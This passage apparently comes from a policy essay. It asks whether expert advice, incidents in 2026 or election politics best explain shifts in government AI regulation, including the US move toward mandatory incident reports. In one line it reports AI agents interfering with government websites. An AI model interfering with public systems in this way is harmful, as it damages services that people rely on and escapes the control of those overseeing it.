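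Expert advice has probably influenced what governments write more than what they do. After Bletchley, 30 countries, including the United States, China and India, nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. The report came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit, so governments had the same summary of the evidence when China and India signed the Paris statement and the United States and Britain refused. The advice may have helped spread a common list of dangers, since weapons and loss of control appear in both the EU's code and China's framework. But the lists may also overlap because some of the same experts have advised several governments and because officials copy each other's documents.

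The incidents of 2026 are a better test because every government learned of them at about the same time. They can't explain the EU's rules or New York's law, which came earlier, and they didn't immediately persuade Trump, who called the danger a hoax two months after the attack on Hugging Face. They fit his agencies' behaviour better. Clayton's force wanted incident reports after AI agents interfered with government websites. That interference gave officials a practical problem, whatever they thought about extinction.

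Trump himself changed his tone in November, just after an election in which more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. He also needed Democratic votes to pass any new law. Politics therefore explains the timing better than the incidents do, although the incidents may have influenced the voters.

The Super Intelligence Force must report within 120 days, by 1 February 2027. By then Democrats will control both chambers of Congress and New York's law will be in force. If the White House then accepts mandatory incident reports, it will be hard to tell whether it did so because of the incidents, the election or the wish for one national standard. Britain and India learned of the same incidents but have had no change of government since, so if either made reports mandatory, the incidents would be a more likely reason.
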